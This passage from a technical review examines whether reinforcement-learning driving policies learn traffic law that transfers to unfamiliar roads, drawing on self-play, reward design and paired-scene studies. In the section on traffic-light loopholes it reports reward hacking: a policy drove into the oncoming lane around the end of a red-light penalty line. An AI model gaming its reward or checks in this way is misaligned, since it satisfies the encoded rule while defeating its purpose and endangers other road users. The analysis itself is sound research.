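At the five-way intersection, the RL policy succeeded in 99.7 per cent of runs in both kinds of traffic, matching its success rate on its training junctions. The roundabout was much harder. In regular traffic, crashes were about 19 times as common there as at a training junction, and longer runs explain only part of the increase, since they took three to four times as long. Still, the policy got through the roundabout most of the time without having trained on one, and did so far more often than the two policies trained to copy human drivers at the same four junctions.

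The individual runs that Cai and colleagues describe are more useful than the success rates for judging whether the policy follows the law. At the roundabout, the policy slowed down for a car on its left that was about to leave, as a careful driver might. At the five-way intersection, it let one car pass, then got across by accelerating in front of another, which slowed from 20.7 to 12.8 km/h. Cai and colleagues present this as skilful interaction, but if the other driver had priority, the policy also failed to give way. We can't tell whether it did, because the study records speeds and collisions but not priority.

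They also ran the policy on recordings from real roundabouts. In their examples, it kept its speed and went ahead of a slow car, but braked for faster ones. Training rewarded exactly this behaviour, but in law a slow car has the same right of way as a fast one.

### What the policy observes

How well these policies transfer depends heavily on how the observation describes the road. Map coordinates cause the same problem in an observation as in a rule predicate. An invented example compares three places where our car approaches a line and another car approaches the point where their paths cross.

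| | Training roundabout | New roundabout | Junction with a main road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our position on the map | (40, 10) | (310, −85) | (−120, 60) |
| Our distance to the line | 12 m | 12 m | 12 m |
| Other car's distance to the crossing point | 20 m | 20 m | 20 m |
| Other car's speed | 8 m/s | 8 m/s | 8 m/s |
| Who has priority | Other car | Other car | Our car |

A policy that relies on the first row receives values at the new roundabout that it was never trained to handle. The next three rows are relative measurements and are identical at the two roundabouts. A policy that uses only these will behave the same way at both, as it should.

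The policy will also do the same thing in the last column, where that is wrong. Relative measurements make places look alike when the distances and speeds match, even where the law differs. The policy therefore also has to observe who has priority, which the black and white cars in the Parma intersection study indicated.

All the Parma policies used pictures centred on the car, and MetaDrive measures progress along the lane, so none of these policies had to cope with unfamiliar map coordinates. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a policy trained by imitation in two small towns with two-lane streets could follow a curved, multi-lane road in a third town. Its input did not include its position on the map. The paper suggests, as an interpretation, that the policy had learned to respond to its immediate surroundings. The policy also received a path of points to follow,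 which may explain much of its success.

The graph representation described earlier goes further than relative distances because it treats every pair of nearby vehicles the same way. But Peiss, Wohlgemuth and colleagues (2023) point out in *Graph-Based Autonomous Driving with Traffic-Rule-Enhanced Curriculum Learning* that a graph of vehicles contains almost nothing on a nearly empty road, and the car can't work out where the road is. They therefore included the car's angle relative to its lane and its distances from the edges of the lane and the road. They also used the STL robustness of three German rules (on safe distance, needless braking and speed limits) as both inputs and rewards.

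They trained the policy on German motorway recordings with a curriculum, meaning stages of increasing difficulty. In one version, the car first had to reach a goal in its own lane on an almost empty road. By the fourth and last stage, it shared the road with up to 30 other vehicles, and the goal could be in any lane. In the other version, the traffic was dense from the start.

Including the rules made the policy better at reaching its goal, but also led to slightly more collisions in the version with dense traffic. Peiss and colleagues report goals reached, collisions and departures from the road, but not how often the policy obeyed each rule. They tested only on motorways, so the study doesn't show whether the graph would help at a junction.

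In the dense-traffic version of the curriculum, the policy reached its goal much less often once the goal could be in another lane, even though the roads and the representation had not changed. Peiss and colleagues suspect that the policy had settled on same-lane driving in the first three stages and did not adapt. A good representation of the scene makes it possible to transfer what a policy has learned, but it does not make up for behaviour the policy never learned, such as changing lanes.

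*An Enhanced Graph Representation for Machine Learning Based Automatic Intersection Management* (2022) shows a similar limit across layouts. It studies a learned controller that coordinates all the vehicles at an intersection, rather than a policy for one car. The researchers trained a separate model for each size of intersection and tested it on the others. Models using the new graph representation transferred better than those using an older one, but models trained on small intersections handled less traffic at large ones. One obstacle seems to have been a lane that splits in two, which the small intersections did not have. Transfer from large intersections to small ones should be easier, because the large ones contain all the relations between vehicles that occur in the small ones.

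### Skill and law

Experiments that test RL driving policies on new layouts differ in whether the policy could have learned to yield because the law requires it, and in whether anyone checked that it had.

| Experiment | Policy could observe who had priority | Penalty for failing to yield without a crash | Failures to yield counted on unseen roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parma roundabouts | No | Yes, a small one | No |
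| Parma intersections | Yes | No | No |
| PGDrive, MetaDrive and TrafficGen | No | No | No |
| Junctions to a roundabout | No | No | No |

These results do show that an RL policy can learn to adjust its speed to other vehicles and keep doing so on roads of a different shape. This is more than memorising, and it is a large part of what yielding requires. But a policy that brakes whenever a crash looks likely would produce the same results as one that recognises who has priority, and most of these rewards did not favour the second over the first.

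Apart from tests of self-play policies in new towns, recent work has added little to the last column. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) does at least count giving way to pedestrians as a separate rule. The policy mentioned earlier, which gave way correctly in every condition after fine-tuning with RL, comes from this paper. Before fine-tuning, when it had only learned to copy a scripted driver in CARLA, it gave way in none of the test images where the rule applied, possibly because the scripted driver reacted to red lights and vehicles ahead but not to pedestrians. The RL reward included +1 for each rule the policy satisfied and −1 for each rule it broke, averaged over the rules that applied. Two other versions, trained with different RL algorithms, gave way in about 86 to 90 per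 cent of cases.

This is the clearest sign so far that a reward for a specific legal duty can teach a policy something that copying did not, but it is weak evidence about new layouts. Dagda and colleagues tested the policy on held-out images of situations such as pedestrian crossings, rain and motorway driving, and they do not describe this as a test in a new town. The policy never drove through the scenes. Software predicted the car's motion a moment ahead and checked whether it was starting to slow down. The same software had calculated the reward, so if it got a scene wrong, it would have made the same mistake in training and testing.

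The version with the perfect record also braked more in general. When driving straight, it braked in 38.7 per cent of cases, compared with about 30 per cent for the other two. Some of that braking was presumably for pedestrians. A paired test without them would show how much would have happened on an empty road.

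## Which traffic rules emerge from large-scale self-play, and which break?

Most of the RL policies described so far were trained on a thousand maps or fewer, among scripted or recorded traffic. Self-play allows much more training, because copies of the policy drive the other vehicles. After enough self-play, a policy has encountered too many situations to have memorised them. It can still learn the wrong rules, and the terms of the reward explain most of the mistakes.

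### How self-play works

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, describe Gigaflow, a simulator that Apple researchers built for this kind of training. Each episode runs like this:

1. The simulator places up to 150 vehicles at random on a map and gives each one a destination, often with a few points to pass on the way.
2. It draws a set of reward weights for each vehicle. Some drivers lose a lot for a crash and others almost nothing. Each driver observes its own weights but nobody else's.
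3. Every 0.3 seconds, the same neural network chooses an action for every vehicle, based on what that vehicle can observe.
4. Each vehicle collects its own reward, and PPO updates the shared network on everyone's experience. The traffic therefore changes as the policy does.

Reward conditioning gives the policy its own reward weights as an input, so one network can drive in many styles and a tester can pick a style after training by setting the weights. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that lowering the red-light weight makes their policy more likely to run red lights. A compliance rate for such a policy therefore means little without the weights the tester chose.

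A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving. It takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors and costs less than $8,000, at the stated rate of under $5 per million km. The run contains about a trillion steps, while the trained networks have six million parameters.

The roads in Gigaflow vary much less than the driving. It uses eight CARLA maps with 136 km of road in total, which it stretches, shears and mirrors into 128 variants. It also randomises the traffic lights. Up to 5 per cent of vehicles occasionally can't see the others, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply for no reason, so the policy can't rely on other vehicles to cooperate.

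### Which rules the rewards contain

*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a later self-play system of the same name from the company Applied Intuition. The table compares its penalties with those of Gigaflow and of the policy that Sisask and colleagues trained for Tartu, Estonia. Where the table gives a range, each driver gets a random weight within it.

| Behaviour | Gigaflow | Tartu | TerraZero |
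|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the line at a red light | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 3, plus 0.1 per m/s |
| Ignoring a stop sign | Unclear | None | 5 |
| Driving against the lane direction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exceeding the posted speed limit | None | None | None for cars |
| Failing to yield, without a crash | None | None | None |

The Gigaflow paper contradicts itself about whether its policy was penalised for running stop signs. The main text lists stop signs among the penalties, but the appendix describes the stop-line term as a penalty for crossing at a red light. Sisask and colleagues also noticed this. The policy almost never ran a stop sign on CARLA, but we can't tell whether it stopped because of a penalty.

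Any yielding must therefore come from the penalty for crashes, as it did in most of the experiments on new layouts.

### What Gigaflow achieved

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues claim that robust and naturalistic driving emerges entirely from self-play, and their results are the strongest case for broad transfer. Their policy never saw human driving and had no extra training for any benchmark, yet it beat the best specialised system on all three benchmarks tested: CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, a simulator that runs eight-second scenarios from Waymo's recordings. On nuPlan it scored 93.8, against 92.2 for the previous best. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. The researchers watched all 187 and considered only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In Gigaflow's own simulator, with every driver set to be cautious, cars averaged 3 million km between incidents.

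These figures measure safety more than compliance with traffic law. An incident here means a collision or leaving the road. The Waymax score combines progress, collisions and leaving the road, and nuPlan does not count red-light violations. CARLA counts both red-light and stop-sign violations, but Gigaflow trained on variants of CARLA's maps, so those layouts were not new.

The only evidence about traffic rules on unfamiliar roads comes from two parts of the nuPlan score. The policy got 99.6 out of 100 for driving in the right direction and 99.9 for keeping to the speed limit. The direction score is an achievement on new maps, though Gigaflow's mirrored maps had already exposed the policy to traffic on both sides of the road. The speed score may have little to do with learning, because the simulator capped each car's speed at its assigned maximum during training.

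The treatment of red lights is more informative, because stopping at one delays the driver. Gigaflow's discount factor is 0.999 per 0.3-second step, so a reward loses about 3 per cent of its value if it arrives ten seconds later and about 18 per cent if it arrives a minute later. If a goal worth 1 lies just beyond the light, and we ignore crashes and later goals, running a ten-second red light increases the return only for drivers whose penalty is below 0.03. Running a one-minute red light does so for all drivers whose penalty is below 0.18, which is about six times as many.

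Cusumano-Towner and colleagues recognised this problem and kept red lights to ten seconds or less in training. They also removed a small time penalty for cars that stand still. They report that the policy still waits at the much longer red lights in the benchmarks, and attribute this to the policy being reactive. The network has no memory, so it can't track how long it has been waiting. The policy therefore generalises to red lights longer than those in training, but this depends on its inability to detect the difference.

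### What emerged in Tartu without a direct reward

Sisask and colleagues wanted to build a similar system that could eventually run on a real car. They trained on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes, in squares of 200 by 200 metres with 32 vehicles each. Their main policy had about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's and 57 years of driving experience instead of 9,500, so some of its faults may come from its smaller scale. They then checked by hand how it drove in constructed scenarios in Tartu, so the following results are for the city it was trained on.

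**Turning from the correct lane** was the clearest success, with the single failure in 128 scenarios mentioned earlier. The timing was less human, because the policy usually changed lanes almost at once before right turns but waited until one to three seconds before left turns. No reward term covers turning lanes, so the policy probably learned this rule indirectly. The simulator plans each route along legal connections between lanes and gives a reward of 0.25 for each route point that the car reaches to within one to three metres, so a car that turns from the wrong lane risks missing a point.

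**Yielding** emerged too, but without the legal order of priority. In the 63 scenarios where two cars were on course to meet, the cars never collided. The car on the side road gave way, as the law requires, in 41 per cent of them, and the car on the main road gave way in the rest. With so few scenarios, this split is consistent with either car being equally likely to yield. It also fits the earlier finding that hiding the stop lines changed who yielded in only one scenario.

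The rewards may explain why the policy didn't use the lines. Apart from the missing penalty, a line doesn't guarantee that the driver behind it will wait, because some drivers have a very low penalty for crashing. In the last tenth of training, 49 per cent of collisions involved a car with a collision weight below 0.1, although only about 19 per cent of random pairs contain such a car. Other drivers can't observe that weight, so a car's movement is a safer guide than the line. No experiment has tested this explanation.

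**Pedestrian crossings** gave mixed results. When a pedestrian stood waiting at the kerb, the policy stopped in 39 per cent of 64 scenarios. When the pedestrian was already walking, it stopped in 14 per cent, drove past behind the pedestrian in 71 per cent, and cut across in front in 15 per cent. Sisask and colleagues count both stopping and passing behind as yielding, for a total of 85 per cent.

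The training pedestrians followed fixed paths and never reacted to cars. Passing behind one is quick and avoids a collision, so a policy gains little by stopping. *SHRED* (2026) instead trains pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles together, which would at least let a pedestrian hesitate or step back.

Speed limits are more likely to be broken, although the study didn't measure compliance with them. On Waymax, the Tartu policy drove 20 per cent further in total than the recorded humans in the same scenarios, compared with 7 per cent for Gigaflow. The Tartu policy had no penalty for speeding, and its inputs didn't include the speed limit.

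### The loophole at traffic lights

Sisask and colleagues also tested the policy on CARLA, where every map was new to it. On one standard set of routes, it had a driving score of 29 and a red-light infraction rate of 2.20, compared with 93 and 0.01 for Gigaflow.

They inspected 110 of the red-light violations. In about 84 per cent, the car had crossed the line before the light turned red, as described earlier. In the other 16 per cent, or about 18 cases, the policy had found a way to avoid the penalty. The training simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and penalises a car for touching the line while it is red. The line does not extend across the oncoming lane, so the policy moved into that lane, drove around the end of the line, and entered the junction on red.

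The reward terms make this attractive. With all weights at their maximum, as in the test, the penalty for crossing the red line is 1. The penalty for driving the wrong way is about 0.025 per 0.1-second step, assuming that the simulator measures direction against the lane the car is in. A one-second detour therefore adds up to about 0.25, a quarter of the penalty for crossing the line. In training, half of the drivers had a wrong-way weight at least ten times lower, so for them the detour carried almost no penalty. Waiting carries no penalty but delays the next route points, which add 0.25 each to the reward, so the detour becomes more attractive the longer the light stays red.

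This is reward hacking in a strict sense, because the policy obeys the rule the simulator encoded. The fault is in how the law was translated into that rule, not in how the policy generalises. A policy that generalised perfectly to every new town would use the oncoming lane there too. Sisask and colleagues propose also penalising any car that drives through the junction while the light is red, whichever lane it came from.

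It is unclear why Gigaflow's policy did not learn the same trick. As far as the Tartu researchers know, its traffic lights and penalty worked in much the same way. The wrong-way penalty doesn't explain the difference either, since Gigaflow's is at most about 0.23 per second at 8 m/s. The cause might be longer training, the larger network or the shape of the CARLA junctions.

### Why the policy did not stop at stop signs

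A stop sign requires a full stop even if the junction is empty. The Tartu policy often didn't make one, and Sisask and colleagues watched 117 of these violations:

| What happened | Share |
|---|---|
| No other vehicle was there, or none that mattered for the manoeuvre | 62% |
| The car stopped to yield, but before or after the proper place | 24% |
| The car failed to stop and created a dangerous situation | 14% |

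The policy mostly stopped for traffic at junctions and drove through otherwise, which matches a small calculation based on its reward. The Tartu reward gives 0.00025 per step while a car moves at 2.5 m/s or more, so three seconds below that speed forfeits 0.0075 and delays later rewards. At an empty junction, nothing offsets this loss. If another car is coming, stopping may prevent a crash, which at 10 m/s carries a penalty of 2 at the maximum weight. Counting only the lost speed reward, stopping then increases the expected reward if it lowers the chance of a crash by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

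The omission was deliberate. The map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and yield signs are much more common in Tartu, so the researchers treated every line as a yield line, where a driver may keep going if nobody is coming. By that standard, the 62 per cent were lawful. The dangerous 14 per cent would have broken either rule. Two of the policy's collisions with vehicles on CARLA also happened because it didn't yield at a four-way stop.

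A penalty for failing to make a full stop is fairly easy to write. TerraZero requires a car to stay below a certain speed for a set time before it may cross the line. A penalty for failing to yield is harder to write, and Sisask and colleagues say they have not yet found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car has yielded. The formal German intersection rules might supply one, but nobody seems to have tried them in self-play at this scale.

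### New cities and new traffic

Wu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a self-play policy depends on its training maps. They trained five policies, each on a different set of maps: Waymo's, five CARLA towns, all four nuPlan cities, only nuPlan's American cities, and only Las Vegas. They tested each policy on Waymo's maps and on each nuPlan city, with about 100 scenarios per combination. The safety score was the lowest of four measures, covering at-fault collisions, staying on the road, driving direction and time to a possible collision.

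The training source made almost no difference. Average safety ranged only from 0.722 to 0.740 across the five policies, and no policy did consistently better on its home maps. The policy trained on just five synthetic towns did about as well as those trained on hundreds of thousands of real scenes. This differs sharply from the MetaDrive experiments, where training on more generated maps didn't help on real roads. Wu and colleagues credit the randomisation of traffic, vehicles and rewards, but they didn't train a policy without it to check.

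Singapore was a sharper test because traffic there keeps left. The policy trained only on American cities had never encountered left-hand traffic, yet it scored 0.747 for realism there, almost the same as the 0.748 of the policy whose training included Singapore. It would have failed badly if it had learned to keep right. Instead, it had learned the correct general rule of following the lane's direction, which its observation includes.

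The test does not show whether the policy also yields correctly in Singapore, because the safety score doesn't cover priority, red lights or stop signs. Although TerraZero penalises red-light and stop-sign violations in training, Wu and colleagues report no compliance rate for either. They cite *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) for the view that such transfer is a key sign of genuine robustness. That seems fair for collisions and lane direction, but a policy could be robust in this sense and still ignore stop signs.

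The nuPlan benchmark has the same limitation. Wu and colleagues list these component scores, including those of CaRL, another planner trained with RL:

| Driver | Driving direction | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| TerraZero | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| CaRL | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| Hand-written lane follower | 99.2 | 97.2 |
| Replayed human drives | 99.3 | 96.5 |

All three RL policies appear to obey the law here, although TerraZero had trained on these maps and Gigaflow had not. But a simple program that follows its lane and keeps its distance matches CaRL's direction score, so most scenes evidently give a car little reason to enter the wrong lane. On a harder benchmark with construction zones, accidents and blocked lanes, TerraZero's direction score fell to 88.8. Some of those scenes require overtaking with oncoming traffic, and the score doesn't distinguish between necessary and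 unnecessary driving in the wrong lane.

*DriveZero* (2026), a system from the carmaker Xiaomi, adds less evidence about which rules emerge, because self-play is optional in its training. Its RL policy normally trains in worlds built from nuPlan recordings, among vehicles that follow a hand-written model. Adding self-play improved its nuPlan results only slightly, which the developers attribute to the benchmark's use of the same kind of hand-written traffic. A camera-based planner that learned from this RL policy scored 46.6 on HUGSIM without training on it, but that overall score doesn't show which traffic rules the planner followed.

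A new city also has different drivers. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested the effect of different drivers separately by putting a self-play policy into 1,000 difficult Waymo scenarios with several kinds of traffic. It scored 59 among vehicles driven by a similar self-play policy, 47 among vehicles driven by a model trained to imitate humans, and 37 among recordings of human drivers, which don't react to it. The paper concludes that self-play policies overfit to their training opponents.

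Some of that drop occurred because replayed traffic is harder. A hand-written planner, which had no training opponents, also fell from 29 among self-play vehicles to 21 among replayed ones. Among human-imitating vehicles, however, the planner scored 30, slightly higher than among self-play vehicles, while the self-play policy lost a fifth of its score, which is better evidence of overfitting. The benchmark does not score behaviour at traffic lights or stop signs, so it measures whether a policy copes with unfamiliar drivers but not whether it obeys traffic law around them.

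### Rules that coordinate and rules that cost time

Some rules help every driver as soon as most drivers follow them. Keeping to one side of the road is the standard example. Suppose two approaching cars each gain 1 if they choose the same side of the road, their own right or their own left, and lose 2 if they don't. If a share p of drivers keep right, then

value of keeping right = p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

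value of keeping left = (1 − p) − 2p = 1 − 3p

A driver does better by keeping to whichever side most other drivers use, so self-play should settle on one side, but the reward doesn't determine which. A full stop at an empty junction delays the driver whatever the others do, so a policy can learn to make one only if it is penalised for not stopping.

Rules of the first kind seem likely to transfer better to new roads. No study here tests this directly, so the following comparison is an inference from separate experiments. It also has to account for whether the reward included the rule.

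| | Rule in the reward | Rule not in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Helps drivers coordinate | Lane direction: 99.6 out of 100 (Gigaflow on nuPlan) | Who goes first: lawful in 41% of cases (Tartu) |
| Costs time, no immediate benefit | Red lights: almost no violations (Gigaflow on CARLA) | Full stop at an empty junction: often ignored (Tartu policy on CARLA) |

Red lights belong in the bottom row because of how these systems train. On real roads, lights coordinate traffic by giving one direction red while the other has green. Gigaflow gives each light its own random timing, so a red light in training did not reliably indicate what the crossing traffic would do, and the penalty for running it was the main reason to stop.

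In this table, whether the reward included a rule predicts compliance better than the kind of rule does. The comparison is rough because it mixes two policies of very different size, and only the lane-direction and stop-sign results come from maps that the policy had not trained on. Still, it suggests that the success with lane direction, including in Singapore, may owe as much to the explicit penalty as to the rule's usefulness.

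The kind of rule matters more when there is no penalty for breaking it. The Tartu policy did not habitually stop at empty junctions, but it did develop a way of deciding who goes first that prevented collisions in all 63 scenarios, though it differed from the legal one. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general limitation of pure self-play, which can produce conventions that work among copies of the policy but are incompatible with people. *SPACeR* (2025) raises the same concern and uses a model of human driving to guide the training.

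An unfamiliar convention can also leave a car stuck. On CARLA, the Tartu policy sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle and stopped face to face with oncoming traffic, after which neither car moved. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most failures of a well-trained self-play policy are timeouts, in which the car keeps yielding or stays deadlocked. Its method goes back to an earlier moment, retries the task in other driving styles, and trains the policy on the retries that succeed. A retry qualifies only if it causes no new or earlier collision or road departure for any other vehicle. No condition requires the car to respect priority, so the method could teach a hesitant car to take someone else's right of way.

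A cleaner test of the two kinds of rule would be to train one policy with the lane-direction penalty and another without it, on the same maps, and then run both in a new city. If the policy trained without the penalty also kept to one side there, the convention would have emerged from coordination alone. Repeating the experiment with the stop-sign penalty would show how much obedience to a rule that slows the car depends on the penalty.

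## What do controlled changes to a scene reveal about the cues a policy follows?

Paired tests change one thing in a scene to find out which cues a trained policy follows. They don't require retraining, so they take less computation than training a policy twice to measure what one penalty contributes.

### How a paired test isolates a cue

An average score on new roads can't identify the cues a policy follows, because a new road differs from the old ones in many ways at once. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) tested a driving model of the same name on long routes through one CARLA town. It scored 28.6 out of 100 when its training data included that town, but only 13.4 when they removed the town from the data. The town had made up almost 40 per cent of the data, so the scores don't show whether the first model had memorised the town or the second did worse because it had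 trained on less variety.

In a paired test, the place and the traffic stay the same. Let y be 1 if the policy succeeds and 0 if it fails. The effect of the change is then the average, over all pairs, of

y(changed scene) − y(original scene)

A difficult junction lowers both terms, so its difficulty largely cancels out.

Comparing one original scene with one changed version proves little. In one simulator, Gao and colleagues had models drive each turn from eight slightly different starts, for example half a metre to one side or 1 m/s faster. Most models passed from some starts and failed from others on between 23 and 41 per cent of the turns. A policy that fails only the changed scene may therefore have been close to failing the original too, so the tester needs many pairs or repeated runs.

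Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025), which adapts it to RL, illustrates it with a program that computes factorials. If the program returns r for n, it must return r × (n + 1) for n + 1, and the tester can check this without knowing the correct factorial of either number. Similarly, a tester doesn't need to know exactly how hard a car should brake, only that it should be going slower at the line if the light is red. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to turn written traffic rules into such tests. Each test has a road situation, a change such as adding a traffic signal, and the response the rule requires.

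### One hundred pairs of routes

In *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), the PlanT researchers applied the paired design to complete drives. They built 100 pairs of short CARLA routes covering 17 new kinds of scenario. One route in each pair is familiar, with either a standard CARLA scenario or an ordinary stretch of road. The other has the same location and traffic but adds something new, such as an unfamiliar obstacle.

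The researchers tested seven learned models three times each. They also tested a hand-written expert program that receives the true positions of all objects. They had extended this program to cover the new scenarios.

| Driver | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
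| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| Hand-written expert | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The learned models' success rates fell by an average of 22.8 per cent in relative terms. The average success rate fell by 15 percentage points, from 63 to 48 per cent. The expert's small drop shows that the new scenarios can be solved, but not that hand-written programs generalise better, since the researchers had written code specifically for these scenarios.

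Gerstenecker and colleagues looked for causes only in the four models that did well on the familiar routes. HiP-AD and SimLingo use cameras, and TransFuser++ adds a laser scanner. PlanT 2.0 gets a list of objects with their true positions from the simulator, so poor perception can't explain its failures. The scores below are out of 100 and use the researchers' combination of driving score and success rate.

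The largest drop, 54 per cent on average, came in scenarios that call for behaviour the models had rarely or never seen in training, such as waiting behind a complete blockage or following pedestrians walking in the lane. On one route, all four models scored about 100 in the familiar version, where the road is open, and 0 when a wall blocked it. Because this pair compares an easy task with a harder one, it shows that the models can't do the harder task, but not which cue they normally follow. Pairs in which the right behaviour stays the same are more useful for identifying that cue.

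### Stop signs and right of way

Only a few of the 17 kinds of scenario involve a specific legal duty. In one, the researchers partly covered stop signs with snow, stickers and other textures, and three of the four models were unaffected. One of the three, PlanT 2.0, receives each stop line as an entry in its list of objects and never sees the sign, so covering it could hardly have made a difference. The results for the other two, HiP-AD and TransFuser++, are better evidence that a model can recognise a stop sign that looks different from those in training.

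SimLingo's stop infractions rose from 6 to 33 per cent of scenarios. The model still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA counts as an infraction. The test also has no version without the sign, so a policy that stops at every junction of that shape would pass even if it did not use the sign.

The right-of-way scenario is harder to interpret. In standard CARLA, only emergency vehicles take the model's right of way at a junction. When the researchers replaced the emergency vehicle with an ordinary car, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 collided more often. Both seem to have learned that only emergency vehicles take their right of way.

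The swap does change who has priority in law, though. Drivers generally have to let an emergency vehicle through, but they keep their priority over an ordinary car that jumps a light. So a policy isn't wrong just because it treats the two differently, but it is wrong to carry on when the other car clearly isn't going to stop. That makes the pair more a test of collision avoidance than of priority. PlanT 2.0's object list has a separate category for emergency vehicles, which makes it easy for the model to link braking to the category instead of the other vehicle's movement.

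### Cones and warning signs

The clearest shortcuts appeared at construction sites. In the standard scenario, a warning sign and a row of cones block the lane, and the car has to go around them. When the researchers removed the sign, TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to 0, while SimLingo's fell only from 76 to 56. When they removed the cones and left the large sign in the lane, PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0, even though the model was given the sign's exact position.

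The exact scores are uncertain because 100 pairs across 17 kinds of scenario give only about six pairs of each kind, and the construction pairs cover several different alterations. But PlanT 2.0's failure fits what its developers had already found by editing its list of objects and looking at the path it planned. When they removed the cones, it planned to drive into the sign. When they moved the whole site to the opposite lane or the side of the road, it still planned to swerve as if its own lane were blocked. In the later driving tests, it swerved around a mailbox on the centre line, probably because the mailbox stood where a cone usually would.

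Gerstenecker and colleagues found other shortcuts by the same method:

- **The car's own angle.** To pass an obstacle by using the oncoming lane, a driver has to wait for a gap. The researchers rotated the car while traffic was still coming. At around 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving in all four scenarios they tried. The expert that PlanT 2.0 had copied only ever turned out when the road was clear, so in training a car that had started to turn was always safe to continue.
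- **The speed limit.** With a higher limit, the model planned to stop closer to a crossing pedestrian. It doesn't observe its own speed, so it appears to use the limit as a substitute. If the car is in fact moving slowly, the model may brake too late or even accelerate.
- **The arrangement of parked cars.** In one scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the model. The model plans to slow down before that car moves, apparently because it recognises the arrangement of cars, which is unique to this scenario. When the researchers placed it less than 6 metres from the parked car, it planned to drive on at 36 km/h.

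The third is the closest to memorising a scenario. The other two would work on any road where the cue and the right behaviour go together, as when a policy slows for curved kerbs.

### Changes that made little difference

Other results from *Fail2Drive* count against the idea that the models only memorise. In one category, they had to slow down or stop for something that looked or behaved differently from training, such as the altered stop signs, animals instead of pedestrians, or a car that brakes without brake lights. The four models lost only 7 per cent of their score on average. But HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras than to pigs and crocodiles, perhaps because deer and zebras have visible legs like a pedestrian's.

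The models were also mostly unaffected by distractions such as a construction site beside the road or a crowd on the pavement. Performance fell by about 4 per cent on average, although PlanT 2.0 lost 14 per cent and HiP-AD improved. PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo drove about 10 per cent slower. One distraction, a printed picture of a red light, would be the most interesting for traffic law, but the study reports results only for the category as a whole.

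The models did fairly well in both categories, so they must have learned something about what to brake for. A policy that braked for anything unusual would do well only in the first category, and one that ignored anything unfamiliar would do well only in the second.

Steering around unfamiliar obstacles transferred much less well, with an average loss of 34 per cent, probably because the expert brakes in many situations but changes lanes in only a few, and always in the same way. This result is mildly encouraging for traffic law, since most of the duties in this report require a car to slow down or wait, not to steer around something.

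### What carries over to reinforcement learning

All seven models learned mainly by imitation, so these results show which cues a network can pick up, not what a reward for obeying the rules would produce. Some of the shortcuts come from the expert's driving. An RL policy that pulled out into oncoming traffic would crash and lose reward, so it would be less likely to learn to treat the car's own angle as a sign that the road is clear.

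Other shortcuts come from the training scenes, and RL does not automatically prevent them. If every construction site in training has cones, a policy can avoid crashing there just by steering around cones, and it then has the same problem as one that slows for curved kerbs.

Imagine a car following another up to a traffic light. Two policies, one that obeys the light and one that copies the car ahead, would behave like this:

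| Light | Car ahead | Policy that obeys the light | Policy that copies the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Green | Drives on | Goes | Goes |
| Red | Drives on | Stops | Goes |

Only the last row tells the two apart, and it never occurs if the other drivers in training all obey the law.

Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, ran this test on an RL policy in a simple grid world. The reward was +10 for crossing the light correctly and −10 for running it or crashing. During training, they randomised the colour the policy observed, so that it had to rely on the car ahead. When that car then drove through a red light, the policy followed it. A second policy, which could see the light but not what the other car was doing, stopped in the same situation, which shows that the altered scene could be handled correctly. Because the researchers deliberately made the light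 useless during training, the experiment shows that the test can detect the shortcut, but it doesn't show how often RL would otherwise learn it.

Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) kept the traffic light visible in *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*. They used offline RL, which learns from a fixed set of recorded actions and rewards. In their grid world, a tile flashed yellow, like a brake light, whenever the car ahead was stopped or blocked. Following the tile instead of the traffic light was the right choice in 98 per cent of the data. The test scenes included a red light without the flashing tile and a green light with it.

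The policy eventually learned to use the light, but it took four times as many training steps as a policy trained without the tile. Training on the examples it was most uncertain about removed most of the delay. Here the shortcut only delayed learning the rule, so whether a policy learns it depends on when training stops. Gupta and colleagues point out that, in a similar maze experiment, the score on typical mazes levelled off long before the policy had learned to handle unusual ones, so a developer who looked only at typical mazes would have stopped training too early.

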